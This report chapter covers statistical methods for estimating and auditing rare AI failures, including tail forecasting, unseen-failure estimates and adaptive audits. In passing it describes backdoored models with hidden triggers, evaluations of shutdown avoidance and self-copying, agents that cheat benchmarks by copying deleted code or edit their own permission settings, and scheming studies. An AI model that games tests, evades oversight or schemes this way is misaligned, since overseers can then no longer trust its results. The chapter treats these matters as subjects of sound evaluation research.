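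Estimates for a single request have a similar limit, because the chance of a harmful reply can depend heavily on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without asking it to find wordings that would get round the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. If one user in 1,000 chose that rewording and everyone else used the original, the average chance of a harmful reply would be about 190 in a million. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200.

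Logs of real traffic don't provide a sufficient reference distribution for splitting, because the method creates new prompts and requires the probability of each one relative to the last. An evaluator could instead train a language model to imitate users and take its probabilities, but the result would depend on how well the model imitates their rarest requests. An attacker would be even harder to represent, since someone who knows which prompt causes a failure can send it every time.

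### Failures with nothing to climb

Splitting works for runaway replies because prompts that produce somewhat long replies are closer than most to producing endless ones, but some failures have no such warning sign.

Suppose an agent leaks confidential files only when its prompt contains a particular 12-digit code. If the agent behaved slightly worse with each correct digit, starting from the first, splitting would find the code. About a tenth of the prompts in each group would have one more correct digit than the rest, so 12 stages would reach a probability of one in a trillion after 10,900 runs. But if the agent behaves perfectly until all 12 digits are right, every prompt in the first group gets the same score, so there is no top tenth to keep. With 10,900 random attempts, there would be about a one in 92 million chance of hitting the code.

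Importance sampling has the same difficulty, because the evaluator needs a proposal distribution in which the code appears more often, and she doesn't know the code. Sampling from an unsafe version of the model wouldn't help her find it either. That version might leak files in reply to ordinary prompts, and the importance weights would then correctly show that the original model almost never does so on those prompts, but she would learn nothing about the prompt that contains the code.

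A partial version of this problem can occur even with a graded measure. In one of RARETRAP's tests on Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row, and Eshra and colleagues give no probability for that test. They note that tied scores can bias the estimate. If 30% of a group reaches the threshold because many replies have the same length, but the method counts the stage as 10%, the estimate is a third of what it should be.

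Splitting can also give a consistent but wrong estimate when a model fails in more than one way. Suppose ten prompts in 100,000 cause a failure, but only one of the ten lies at the end of a gradual rise. The other nine look ordinary until they fail. About nine times in ten, the first 1,000 prompts will include none of those nine, and the later groups will be variations on prompts from the gradual route. The evaluator will then report a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, and most repeat runs will give a similar estimate.

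If an AI grader supplies the severity score, splitting will also select prompts that the grader wrongly scores as severe, so the evaluator should read the final group of about 1,000 prompts and discard the false alarms. Reply length does not have this problem, because a computer can count tokens exactly.

A model's internals may show that it is getting closer to a failure when its outputs don't. In a talk summarised as *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Prompts set in 2031 might produce faultless replies while some activation inside the model moves closer to the point where its behaviour changes. He argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for estimating rare failures than those that use only its outputs.

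For some triggers, even that may not help a search. Wu and Hilton discuss failures tied to SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 apparently random bits. If a model fails only when those bits take one particular value, nobody knows a practical way to find such an input, and a near miss looks no different from any other input. Someone who understood how the model worked could still calculate the probability of failure, which is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ (about 1 in 10⁷⁷) if the function's outputs behave like random bits.

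## Forecasting the worst case from smaller samples

Importance sampling and splitting both make failures happen more often. An evaluator can instead measure how close the model comes to failing on each test query, and use the queries where it came closest to forecast what would happen over many more.

### How the largest values behave

*Extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum approaches a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, that shape is one of three, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull.

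A related result covers every value above a high threshold. If a value is above the threshold, the chance that it exceeds it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or exp(−y/σ) when ξ is zero. The number σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. Consider the level that one draw in n exceeds. When ξ is zero (Gumbel), this level rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. When ξ is positive (Fréchet), each rise is larger than the last, and when ξ is negative (Weibull), the rises shrink and the level approaches a ceiling.

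An evaluator who knows σ and ξ can therefore extrapolate the upper tail of her sample beyond its largest value. She has to estimate both parameters from the values above the threshold, and *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the difficulty of choosing that threshold. A low threshold leaves more values to fit, but the formula may not describe them well.

### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

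*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to language models. A single reply either shows a failure or doesn't, so a harmless reply gives little information about how close the model came to failing. But each query also has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the failure. A query that has only received harmless replies can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

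The method has six steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query, by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of one particular reply from the model's token probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b.
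5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert that score back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line is the Gumbel case, with ξ equal to zero. Jones and colleagues note that many distributions have maxima of this form. They also draw an analogy with the steady improvement of language models trained with more computing power, but they offer it as intuition and test the line with experiments. The conversion in step 3 keeps the extended line from giving a probability above 1.

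Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and wants to forecast the worst of a million. Her fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 1 in a million at the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. This makes a = −5.679 and b = −19.517. Since ln 1,000,000 = 13.816,

ψ = −(13.816 − 19.517) / (−5.679) = −1.004

p = exp(−exp(1.004)) ≈ 0.065

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by two-thirds:

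| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test queries |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test queries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If she had read only one reply to each of her 1,000 queries, she would almost certainly have seen no failures.

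Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from such a line. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, here about 6.5%. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the line in the example gives one query in 2.4 billion. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

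aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In the example, the riskiest 1% of the million queries would produce about 1.3 failures on average, so the aggregate risk is at least 73%. Jones and colleagues likewise found that aggregate risk can be high when no single query is likely to cause a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested Claude models on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of its key word once the model had begun the sentence, because they could calculate these probabilities without sampling. For misaligned actions, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led the model to choose the worse of two answers to questions about seeking power,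 avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

They then drew small test sets from these queries, made forecasts, and compared them with results from much larger sets. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries as well as the riskiest ones. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

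| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 19 | 330 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 11 | 12,500 |

For misuse, the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The very small errors for misaligned actions include cases where the test set already contained a prompt that made the worse answer likely. When no test prompt had raised the probability of that answer above 50%, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the baseline.

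A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for the assumption that no deployment query would be worse than the worst test query. When a deployment query had a risk above 50% and no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

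These tests extrapolated by up to about a thousandfold. For worst-query risk on misuse, the largest extrapolation was from 100 test queries to 90,000. Some tests of aggregate risk used 500,000 queries, but these were drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, which they found too expensive to test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion, one day's traffic on the service in earlier examples, would mean extrapolating a millionfold.

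### Later tests of the method

Step 2 takes a lot of computation when the evaluator wants the probability of any harmful reply rather than of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues suggest that their importance-sampling estimates could help here, and Parulekar and Liu suggest the same of their splitting method.

Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case on unseen queries, but without fitting a tail. They randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

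1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions matched the deployment set well, but that set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the formula gives zero probability to any value above the highest in the test set. The result supports using accurate elicitation probabilities but doesn't test extrapolation beyond the sample.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, did test extrapolation and found larger problems. They took real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their worst-case forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to a deployment set of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

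The forecasts could also be too high. With a similar score and deployment sets ten times the size of the test sets, on average the forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were too low, but those from 5,000 or 25,000 were too high. An evaluator therefore can't treat the error as a safety margin or assume that a larger sample will remove it.

Part of the error occurs even when the tail is exactly straight. The standard method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 event. By chance, that score is sometimes much rarer than that, and on the logarithmic scale these cases pull the line upwards. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that a forecast from ten points for 100 times as many queries will on average give the worst case expected for 460 times as many. This agrees with the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues reported. Placing the points differently removes the average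 error but not the chance variation.

A larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that ξ is zero. Several curves can pass through the same two points in the worked example:

| Shape ξ | Elicitation probability at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | Forecast at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

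Ten scores are far too few to tell these shapes apart. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a large-sample formula for the standard error of ξ, (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. For ten values and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is about 0.32.

Zhou shows that a small sample can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the ξ of its toxicity scores from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard test of whether the formula fitted. Zhou calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ, an evaluator needs at least 1,570 scores above the threshold from each model. If 5% of scores exceed the threshold, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model.

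The choice of scale also matters. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity scores appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. After Zhou converted them to log-odds and used a higher threshold, ξ was between about −0.18 and zero. This is some evidence that such scores have light tails on a suitable scale, but Zhou measured the toxicity of single replies, not elicitation probabilities.

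### Failures that leave no sign in the sample

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a case in a game where a model must keep a password secret. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. Changes over time in how people use a system could have a similar effect.

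An attacker can also repeat a query, whereas the formula for aggregate risk counts only one reply to each. In the worked example, one query gets a harmful reply one time in 15. Someone who finds that query and sends it 100 times has a 99.9% chance of getting a harmful reply at least once.

Even when the distribution is the same, the sample may lack the queries most likely to make the model fail. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual string of characters that makes the model fail 90% of the time, and all other queries are as in the worked example. A random sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing no query with the string. In that case, the evaluator gets the same ten scores, line and forecast as she would if the string had no effect.

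| Among a million deployment queries | Forecast from the line | With the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 6.5% | 90% |
| Expected failures | 1.3 | 19 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 73% | Almost 100% |

About 20 of the million queries will contain the string, and they will cause about 18 of the 19 failures. Checking the fit more carefully wouldn't help, because every point on the line comes from an ordinary query. A sample of 10,000 would make the line more precise but would still have an 82% chance of missing the string. For a 95% chance of including it, she would need about 150,000 queries, and then she could find the failure directly.

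Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can solve this problem using only common queries whose scores carry little information about the rare ones. They propose training the model to make its risk scores easier to extrapolate. In their password game, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely.

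But the training data included the optimised attacks, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the kinds of task they had trained on. Their method can help a developer prepare for a rare trigger she can already produce, but they haven't shown that it works for one she doesn't know about. Training on a risk score can also damage a model in ways the score doesn't measure. In their first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the models' replies to ordinary questions collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept replies normal in 79 of 80 checks and cut the squared error to about a third.

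### Likelihood and severity

An elicitation probability measures how likely a behaviour is but doesn't account for how much harm it does. A query with a 6.5% chance of an insulting reply gets the same score as one with a 6.5% chance of making an agent delete a hospital's records. In the misuse tests, a reply could count as a failure because it contained a key word, even if the rest of the instructions would not have worked.

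Evaluators can apply extreme-value theory to the size of losses directly, as insurers do. If losses above a threshold follow the formula given earlier, they exceed the threshold on average by

σ / (1 − ξ)

The average excess is finite only when ξ is below 1. With σ at $1 million, it is $2 million if ξ is 0.5 and $10 million if ξ is 0.9. In Zhou's pilot, with 100 toxicity scores above the threshold, the 95% interval for the unaltered model's ξ ran from 0.24 to just over 1. If the same interval applied to losses, the average excess could be anywhere from about $1.3 million to infinity.

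The evaluator would also need a record of large losses to fit a statistical model to. A new system may not have one, and test replies can't supply it because nobody acts on them, so they cause no losses.

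## Searching for kinds of failure nobody has listed

The estimates in the last two sections start from a failure someone has already defined, such as an endless reply or a harmful instruction. But new models can fail in ways nobody has listed, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking. Evaluators can search for such failures and sometimes use what they find to estimate how much they are still missing.

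### What a red team can prove

*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail. It is a form of purposive sampling, in which people pick cases because they expect them to be informative. A single success proves that the system can fail in that way, but red teaming doesn't give a failure rate, because the attempts have no known inclusion probabilities.

If a red team makes 500 attempts and 40 succeed, its "attack success rate" is 8%. If the team had skipped its 300 least promising attempts and kept the same 40 successes, the rate would have been 20% for the same system. Neither figure measures how often users will run into the failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of safety, and notes that Anthropic has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can prepare for quantitative tests.

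A search that finds nothing shows only that the team didn't succeed with the methods and time it had. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating a red-teaming exercise does not necessarily widen its coverage if the organisers recruit the team in the same way. If ten security engineers have made 1,000 attempts to steal passwords, another 1,000 from similar engineers will probably not reveal that the system gives dangerous advice in long conversations about medication.

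### Reading for variety

An evaluator can widen her search by grouping traces by content and reading some from each group. To form the groups, a language model can summarise each trace in one line, and a second model can convert each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries end up close together.

Suppose an evaluator sorts a million traces into 200 groups and reads 50 random traces from each, or 10,000 in all. One group contains only 100 traces, in which agents edit their own permission settings, and 25 of the 50 she reads are failures. A uniform sample of 10,000 traces would have included about one from this group.

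However, her sample no longer resembles the population. These 25 failures make up 0.25% of the traces she read, but the group probably contains about 50 failures, which is 0.005% of the million traces. She can correct for this with the weights described earlier, because she drew at random within each group and knows the groups' sizes. But with those weights, a single failure in a group of 100,000 traces would count as 2,000 failures.

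*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that groups the individual actions of AI agents in this way. The tool also compares sets of runs, such as those of several models on the same benchmark, and highlights actions that are unusually common in one set. It revealed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite deleted code. The version history still contained the original code, and some agents had copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

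An AI grader might well have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on another benchmark, SWE-bench, the model described the action as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit.

They also measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten runs. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

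| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, favouring actions more common in one set | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Variety, favouring the set's own most common actions | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Variety alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Selecting for variety alone did worse than random reading, probably because it leads the reader to isolated oddities, most of them harmless. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, favouring the set's own most common actions did as well as the full tool, or nearly as well. Comparing sets made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the reader reached the first clear case at the 4th action instead of about the 62nd. Zhong and colleagues note that the tool's advantage over random reading shrinks when misbehaviour is equally common in every set, and that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible group. Because the tool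 orders the reading by a rule instead of at random, an evaluator can't use weights to turn its findings into a rate.

### Estimating what remains unseen

After reading a random sample, the evaluator can estimate the chance that the next trace will show a kind of failure she hasn't seen before. If f₁ is the number of kinds she has seen exactly once in n traces,

chance that the next trace shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

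This is the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because, if the evaluator set aside each of her n traces in turn and checked whether the others contained the same kind of failure, they wouldn't when that kind appeared exactly once in the sample. So f₁ of the n traces would count as new.

Suppose a random sample of a million traces contains 12 kinds of failure that each appear once. The estimate is then that 12 in every million traces show kinds of failure missing from the sample. At a billion traces a day, that is about 12,000 traces a day, which could all show the same kind of failure or thousands of different kinds.

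Ecologists use the same mathematics to study rare species. Their rough lower estimate for the number of kinds still unseen is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If f₁ is 12 and f₂ is 6, at least 12 kinds probably remain, and a related formula for further sampling gives about eight new ones in the next million traces. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, so the evaluator shouldn't use the second formula to predict how many new kinds will appear in a day's billion traces.

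The estimate of 12 per million is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution, but for a million traces and 95% confidence, it places the estimate only within about 5,070 per million of the truth. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though, by the rule of three, a clean sample of a million is consistent with up to 3 failures per million.

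The formula also assumes independent observations, so for agents the evaluator should count runs instead of turns and treat a kind of failure that appears in only one run as seen once.

### The estimate in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to *fuzzing*, in which a program (the fuzzer) feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. In the paper's main example, a fuzzer sent 973 million inputs to an image-processing library in a week and caused no crashes.

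Böhme avoids the problem of a zero estimate by grouping all inputs, including harmless ones, by the path they take through the program's code. If nothing has crashed, any crash must belong to a group the fuzzer hasn't yet reached. The estimated chance of reaching a new group is therefore a rough upper limit on the chance of a crash. An evaluator could do the same by including harmless kinds of AI behaviour, though many new kinds would be harmless, so the limit would be loose.

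The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, weighted by how likely it is to generate them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's, finds something the tester missed. Similarly, an estimate from ordinary users' traces does not cover attackers who try things ordinary users never would.

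Searchers who learn as they go also make extrapolation harder, because they change the probability of finding each kind of failure. The fuzzer in Böhme's study varied inputs that had already reached new code. Ten minutes into the test, extrapolation predicted that it would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it had covered 83.3%. Böhme found that this bias shrank as testing continued. A red team that discovers a new method of attack could cause a similar jump, so a long run without new findings may not last.

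### What counts as a new kind

The evaluator's estimate depends on how finely she divides failures into kinds. Suppose a million traces contain 500 failures. If she counts each as its own kind, f₁ is 500 and the estimate equals the whole failure rate, 500 per million. If she counts them all as one kind, f₁ and the estimate are both zero. The 12 kinds in the example might include deleting a customer table, deleting a backup and deleting a log, each seen once. Merging these three into "deletes data without permission" would reduce f₁ from 12 to nine, even though the system had not changed.

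*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes this effect in automatic grouping. A method that compares wording puts paraphrases in separate groups, which raises f₁ and the estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers count a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it. The estimate then indicates how often a failure would occur despite those fixes, provided the developer correctly judges what each fix prevents.

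An evaluator may also want to know about kinds of failure she has seen too few times to understand. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach from situations for which a system has no data to those for which it has less than a chosen minimum.

However she defines the kinds, the estimate doesn't measure severity. The 12,000 unfamiliar failures a day could be misplaced commas or deleted hospital records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put an upper bound on the expected harm from unseen failures if the harm has no cap, which is the difficulty with losses described earlier.

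### Why ordinary intervals fail in an adaptive audit

Auditors often choose each test after seeing the results of earlier ones, and stop when they think they have seen enough. This is a sensible way to find failures, but an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size and the sampling plan beforehand.

An auditor who wants to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 traces needs 3,000 clean traces in a row, because a system that fails once in 1,000 would produce such a run only 5% of the time. If she starts again after each failure, stops at the first clean run and reports only that run, she has a 40% chance of wrongly passing such a system within ten attempts. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) links this kind of repeated checking to the many published scientific results that other researchers could not reproduce.

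Choosing what to report causes a similar error. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time on each of 20 types of task, and the auditor reads 50 traces of each type. About one time in five, at least one type will show seven or more failures. If she then reports the ordinary 95% interval for the type that looks worst, it will exclude the true rate of 5%.

### Evidence an auditor can check at any time

An *e-value* measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang interpret it as the money an auditor has after starting with one dollar in a betting game like the one described earlier for financial audits.

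Take the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least p₀. The auditor draws traces at random, and her boldest bet works as follows:

- after a clean trace, she multiplies her money by 1/(1 − p₀);
- after a failure, she loses everything.

If the true rate is p, each trace multiplies her money by (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) on average, which is at most 1 whenever p is at least p₀. As in the earlier game, she can therefore check her total after every trace and reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of error.

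After n clean traces she has (1/(1 − p₀))ⁿ dollars, which reaches 20 when n is about 3/p₀. For a rate of one in a million, that takes about three million clean traces, the same as under the rule of three. Being able to stop at any time doesn't increase the number of traces she needs here, but a single failure before she reaches 20 dollars ends the game.

She can bet more cautiously by comparing p₀ with half that rate. Each clean trace then multiplies her money by (1 − p₀/2)/(1 − p₀), and each failure halves it. The table shows her total under both bets when p₀ is one in a million.

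| Record so far | Boldest bet | Cautious bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million traces, no failures | $2.70 | $1.60 |
| 3 million traces, no failures | $20.10 | $4.50 |
| 6 million traces, no failures | $403 | $20.10 |
| 7.4 million traces, one failure | $0 | $20.20 |

With the cautious bet, she needs twice as many clean traces, but each failure means she needs only about 1.4 million more. She has to choose each bet before she sees the trace it applies to. Otherwise, she could bet boldly on the clean traces and cautiously on the failures.

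Li and colleagues use such bets to limit the chance that the next trace shows a new kind of failure. With a fixed population, this chance can only fall, because each new kind the evaluator finds leaves fewer to discover. An upper limit on the chance for earlier traces therefore still applies to later ones. If she picks a starting point and then reads three million random traces without finding a new kind, she can be 95% confident that the chance is below one in a million. New kinds are common early in a test and would ruin bets made then, so Li and colleagues split the money among bets that start at many different points.

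A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures were sorted into 538 kinds with the help of an AI model. The test treated these sessions as the whole population, so the true chance that the next draw would reveal a new kind of failure was known at every stage. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the method's upper limit on that chance stayed above the true value throughout the first 3,000 draws. The limit took 3,045 draws on average to fall below 10%, partly because the true value was itself slow to fall that far. A version that used cheap AI labels and checked only some of them needed 896 trusted labels instead of 3,045, but it required 8,943 sessions.

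### Two opposed hypotheses

An adaptive auditor usually moves from one type of query to another, looking for a type on which the system does badly, rather than only testing one overall rate. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what she can conclude from this search, even with the 10 to 50 cases that practitioners often use.

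They call a type of query a *failure mode* if it makes up at least a share ε of all queries and the system's average score on it is below a threshold q. The auditor then tests two opposed hypotheses at once:

- The *model's hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists.
- The *auditor's hypothesis* is that her strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m tests.

At each step, the auditor picks a type of query, draws a random case from it, and updates her bets. She concludes that the system has a failure mode if her bet against the model's hypothesis reaches 20, and she passes the system if her bet against her own hypothesis does. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can be better than useless before the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing might still be about to find a failure. She therefore starts betting against her own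 hypothesis only at test m.

A passed audit certifies the system only if the auditor's strategy is *consistent*, meaning that it would eventually settle on a failure mode whenever one exists. Even then, this guarantee holds only in the limit as the budget grows. One consistent strategy is to keep sampling at random while training a model to predict where the system scores badly. An expert who follows her hunches has no such guarantee, although she may find failures faster.

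In simulations based on science questions, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had failure modes, although an auditor who knew where the failure was could prove it existed in about 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such passes as evidence of robustness, and cite earlier criticism that poorly designed red teaming can amount to "security theater". They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers on 88% of cases overall, but on only 58% in its worst category. Their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

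The certificate also allows many failures. In the clinical test, ε was 5% and q was 83%. Suppose a service with a billion queries a day fails on 8 million of them, or 0.8%. Even a group that contained all these failures and made up exactly 5% of queries would score 84%, so the system would have no failure mode under this definition. Lowering ε would help, but the auditor would need far more tests to find the smaller groups.

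### Systems that choose among many candidates

Some systems produce many candidate outputs and use only the one that scores best. A chat service might generate 100 drafts of each reply and show the user the draft that a scoring model rates highest. An evaluator who samples from all the drafts can badly misjudge the replies that users see.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is harmful, and the scoring model always picks a harmful draft when there is one. A set of 100 drafts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, chance of containing at least one, so 9.5% of users would receive a harmful reply. A random sample of drafts would show a failure rate of 0.1%. If the scoring model instead always ranked harmful drafts last, users would never see one, and the same sample would overstate the risk.

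*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) analyses this effect for *surrogate models*, which predict the results of expensive experiments so that researchers can choose promising designs. If a surrogate greatly overrates a share p of random candidates, the chance that the highest-scoring of N candidates is one of those overrated can rise to about N × p when N × p is small.

In one test, two surrogates built by the same method overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each selected its highest-rated candidate from 1,000, the first never selected an overrated one and the second always did. An audit of random candidates could not distinguish the two surrogates, because their overall error rates were almost equal.

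Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing the selection itself. The auditor repeatedly draws a set of candidates, uses the surrogate to choose one, and checks only that one. If about 300 such checks find no failure, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of choices are bad. Checking random candidates instead would take about 30,000 checks to give the same assurance, because with 100 candidates in each set she would have to show that fewer than one candidate in 10,000 is overrated.

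The experiments concern machine-learning designs, but the argument about selection applies equally to drafts of a reply. An evaluator of the chat service should sample the replies that users received, and should not use the scoring model to grade them. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a surrogate's predictions count as measurements, and the procedure certifies the wrong candidate every time because the surrogate is checked only against its own predictions.

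An audit of this kind covers one trained model and one source of candidates, and is no longer valid when either changes. When Ma and Zhao switched to a different objective, they repeated the audit, using 120 checks each time, and all 24 renewed guarantees held.

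## From past samples to a claim about future safety

An audit no longer applies once the system it covered changes, but the people who commission audits usually want to know how the system will behave next month. In 2025, Anthropic tested several OpenAI models that were already in use and wrote that their time in deployment gave "some assurance" against further major surprises. To argue from such a record that a system will be safe, an evaluator has to state what else must be true.

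### The missing premises

Suppose she has read a million random traces and found no failures. To conclude that the system is safe, she needs five more premises.

| Premise | What a sample of traces can contribute | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The records are complete | Nothing, because she can't draw a missing record | A second source to compare them with |
| The grader recognises failures | A test on failures that people have already recognised | Evidence about disguised failures |
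| She has considered every relevant kind of failure | An estimate of how often unseen kinds occur in ordinary use | A search for what attackers could cause |
| Future conditions will resemble past ones | A comparison of older and newer traces | Control over changes, or warning of them |
| The harm from one failure has a limit | Examples of harm so far | Something outside the system that enforces the limit |

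No sample can establish that the records are complete, that conditions will stay the same or that harm has a limit. A sample can partly test the grader and the list of failures. If the evaluator is 90% sure of each of these five premises, and they are independent, she can be only 59% sure that all five hold. If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Reading a hundred times as many traces would lower her bound on the failure rate but do little to raise her confidence that all five premises hold.

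Doubts about the grader can be serious in a large investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and found that the analyses from AI agents were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### How change weakens old evidence

Developers often train a model further after testing it, so an evaluator can't assume that a new version keeps the old version's failure rate. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research, which tests models for *scheming*, or pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers trained models to follow written rules against covert actions such as lying or breaking rules. In tests, this cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%, according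 to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, though part of the fall may have come from models recognising the tests. When the researchers then trained a model for performance alone, deceptive actions increased again.

An agent given a new tool can fail in ways that the old traces never contained. For example, a million clean traces from an agent with no email account provide no evidence about whether it would send confidential files to the wrong person if it had one.

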